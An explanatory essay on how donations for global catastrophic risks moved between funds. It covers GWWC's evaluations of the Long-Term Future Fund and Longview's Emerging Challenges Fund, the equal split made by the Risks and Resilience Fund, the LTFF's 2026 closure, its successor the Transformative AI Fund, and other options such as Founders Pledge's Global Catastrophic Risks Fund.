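Two grants that EA Funds gave as examples in early 2024 show how different the LTFF's work was from Longview's. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page lists $6,000 for one person to spend a month reviewing research on how AI models learn from examples in their prompts, and $27,450 for a former biotech executive to spend three months looking for an organisation to found. Longview's two-stage investigation would make little sense for a $6,000 grant.

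The Long-Term Future Fund had to read far more proposals than its managers, most of whom had other jobs, could study closely. It received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, about four times as many as in 2020, and funded 263. Open applications let the managers find people whom no adviser would have mentioned, while Longview's network was better suited to finding organisations that experts already respected.

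The LTFF also took money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which recommended two grants to EA Funds totalling about $5 million, partly for the LTFF and a sister fund to pass on to others. So a donor who wanted to avoid Open Philanthropy's influence couldn't fully do so by choosing the LTFF over the ECF.

### What Giving What We Can concluded in 2023

Giving What We Can (GWWC) evaluated the two funds separately and then compared them. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it reported that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. But it also found that the fund's managers needed to keep more and better records of their reasoning and were too slow to answer applicants. GWWC attributed most of these problems to the fund's difficulty adding enough grantmaking capacity to keep up with applications.

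Townsend thought the ECF's process had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but added that this didn't mean the ECF's grants were more cost-effective. His caution seems right, because a slow fund with thin records can still find good projects that nobody else will fund. The LTFF also had a fixed bar for funding, which Longview lacked, and its grants were less likely to displace other funders' money.

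GWWC could not say which fund would make better use of an extra dollar. Townsend had leaned towards the LTFF in 2022, when he suspected that some of its smaller grants might be more cost-effective than a typical ECF grant. After evaluating both funds, he no longer thought so.

GWWC recommended both funds, partly because it knew of no clearly better option. This is a modest endorsement, because they were the only two funds for catastrophic risks that GWWC had studied. It had decided to examine just two evaluators in each cause area.

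### The equal split

GWWC started the Risks and Resilience Fund in November 2023 as a default for donors who found it hard to choose between recommended funds. It split the money equally between the ECF and the LTFF. Both could already spend millions of dollars a year, so GWWC didn't expect half of a small fund's money to use up either fund's best opportunities.

GWWC kept to the split. Its list of payments from October 2024 to July 2026 adds up to $619,456, £174,895 and €61,088 for each fund, and the totals match to the cent and penny. The ECF received $325,156 in July 2025, but much of the LTFF's share was delayed until December because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism community.

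Including the first two rounds, each fund received roughly $1.1 million, which is about 3% of what the LTFF granted over its life but almost a third of the ECF's $3.5 million. The ECF may still be holding some of the 2026 payments for its final round. Even so, about a quarter of the ECF's money seems to have come from people who left the choice of fund to GWWC.

The split also lasted longer than the evidence justified. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* lists GWWC as still relying on its 2023 reports for both funds. Those evaluations were quick, and Longview has since grown and many new funders have started supporting AI safety.

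### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, almost certainly wrote it. He was speaking for himself and said the other managers might disagree with parts of it.

The LTFF's managers had other work they considered more valuable. The fund had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own. But processing hundreds of small applications goes much better with full-time staff, and the managers' other work left them too little time for it.

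Parikh also said that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but that by 2026 several had large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building. If he is right, GWWC's finding that gifts to the LTFF were more likely to pay for otherwise unfunded work has probably become less true since 2023.

The last reason was legal and institutional. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and he adjusted which grants he would consider to suit CEA. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but he personally didn't want to make it.

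Parikh and Longview both thought their people could do more good elsewhere, but Longview's notice doesn't mention a crowded field or legal friction. Longview dropped its public fund, though its grantmakers are staying at the organisation. EA Funds replaced the LTFF's team and kept a public fund. It changed the fund's name because Parikh believed the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he didn't want the new managers to inherit a reputation they hadn't earned.

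### How the managers divided the balance

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $0.9 million to start the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and kept control of the other $2.8 million. Some of that will go to people who had already applied to the LTFF, but most will go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the managers.

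On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects in order of priority. Each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder is giving away $8 million and another $2 million, and both want to fund a $100,000 project, they pay $80,000 and $20,000.

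This rule deals with the waiting game that Longview warned about, but it also means LTFF money can reduce what a richer funder pays for the same project. The first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million, with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient Giving's main funder. The LTFF's last grants may therefore displace more of other funders' money than its earlier ones did, although those funders would presumably spend what they save on the next projects in their rankings.

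Habryka was deciding where the LTFF's money should go while running the platform that would receive it. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have been as much as $140,000. One commenter welcomed this but said bias was the more serious conflict, since in such a small field many grantees would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. This worry applies to most funds in the field, including Longview's.

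### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund is the LTFF's closest replacement. EA Funds put Lowe Lundin in charge of it full time and began hiring a grantmaker to work with him. Lundin previously ran an AI grant programme at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh is an adviser. The fund mainly supports technical AI safety, AI governance, and related work such as forecasting. A small minority of grants may go to other questions, including whether AI systems have morally important experiences. The fund considers nuclear and biological projects only where they involve AI.

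Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page puts the typical grant at $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare.

EA Funds argues that a lot of money from the AI boom is about to reach the field, which has too few organisations able to spend it well. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. On this argument, a $25,000 grant now can create an organisation that is ready to use a much larger grant later. This is slightly at odds with Parikh's account of a field that other funders increasingly cover. Both can be right if most of the new funders avoid very small grants or don't take applications all year round. Parikh himself wanted to preserve a well-known place where anyone could apply at any time.

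EA Funds promised quarterly public reports, with the first due by the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge the fund by those. Until then, donors have little evidence to judge it by. GWWC regards the LTFF's seed money as a good sign, because the managers could have granted it themselves. But it's a weak sign, because one advantage Parikh saw in the arrangement was that he and his colleagues could close their fund without lowering their standards much to spend the remaining money.

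### What else a small donor could choose

In late 2026 a small donor could also give to funds run by Founders Pledge, Longview and GWWC.

| Fund | Scope | Who chooses the grants | Who may give | GWWC's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Early-stage work on advanced AI | Lowe Lundin and his team | Anyone | Likely in early 2027 |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Nuclear, biological and AI risks, and conflict between great powers | Founders Pledge's grantmakers | Anyone | None yet |
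| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Research, unofficial diplomacy and training on nuclear policy | Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel at Longview | Anyone, through GWWC | Began in 2026 |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Global catastrophic risks in general | GWWC's researchers, usually by giving to funds they have evaluated | Anyone | GWWC's own fund |

Founders Pledge, a non-profit that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, runs the fund most like the ECF in scope, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund had granted about $3.6 million by the end of 2025, almost the same as the ECF's lifetime total. In 2025 it gave $1.7 million to ten projects, or about $168,000 each. More than half went to unofficial diplomacy, such as talks between American and Chinese experts. Three grants in October 2026 added $250,000 for work on AI and nuclear risk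 and on conflict in space, according to the *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page. Libbie Prescott leads the wider programme, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* page.

The fund had about $7.5 million in hand in December 2025, more than twice what it had ever granted. Founders Pledge said it would spend most of this over the following quarters. If much of it remains, an extra $1,000 may take a while to reach a project, so a donor should probably ask how much is left.

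Founders Pledge and Longview also support some of the same work. Founders Pledge advised a donor to give Pacific Forum $200,000 for US–China nuclear dialogues in 2023, and its fund gave $250,000 in 2025 to start talks that also included Russia. The ECF gave $50,000, the smallest of the three contributions.

In 2025 the two organisations helped found the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, through which several funders pay for projects together. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists PAX sapiens as another founding member, and Founders Pledge also lists Carnegie. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded $5.4 million to 12 projects, more than the ECF granted in four years.

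Longview Philanthropy says the consortium chose those 12 from more than $68 million in promising proposals. If even a quarter of the remaining proposals were worth funding, the nuclear field could use about $15 million more. That makes a gift to Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund less likely to displace other money, at least for now.

Longview is unclear about who can give to that fund. It counts the fund among its private ones, and the fund's page asks potential supporters to get in touch, but Giving What We Can accepts donations to it from anyone. Small donors can therefore still give to one Longview fund, run by two of the ECF's four managers. However, they may not see the reports that Longview sends to large donors.

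An ECF donor who cared mainly about nuclear war or AI has a fairly natural replacement, but a replacement is harder to find for someone who cared mainly about pandemics. Founders Pledge's fund covers biological risks, but the biological work it highlighted in 2025 was about how AI could affect those risks.

### One evaluator ready out of eight

Giving What We Can (GWWC) had hoped to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026. It said that only one of the eight evaluators it approached, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. GWWC aimed to have the result by December, but none seems to have appeared by 5 December.

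GWWC has been slow to evaluate funds beyond its original two. In 2023 Townsend wrote that GWWC aimed to evaluate Founders Pledge's fund in 2024, but by 2026 it still hadn't. The LTFF's good evaluation doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, because the team and scope have changed. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the new fund once it has a track record.

This affects gifts that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund too late for the final rounds of the ECF and LTFF. If the nuclear fund passes, GWWC will probably give it only part of the money received from October to December, because many donors also care about other risks. GWWC will hold the rest until it finishes its evaluations in early 2027, and expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter.

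GWWC still calls its fund the best public option for donors who want to follow the latest research on where to give. It has an interest in saying so, and anyone giving now is trusting GWWC to make a good choice later. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if good projects will still be available in the spring. EA Funds is more worried about delay, and cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately for building the field. GWWC suggests that donors who want their money spent sooner consider the other three funds, though it doesn't yet recommend any of them.

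If none of the evaluators passes in 2027, GWWC expects its own researchers to choose grants, with expert advice, until it finds an evaluator it can rely on.
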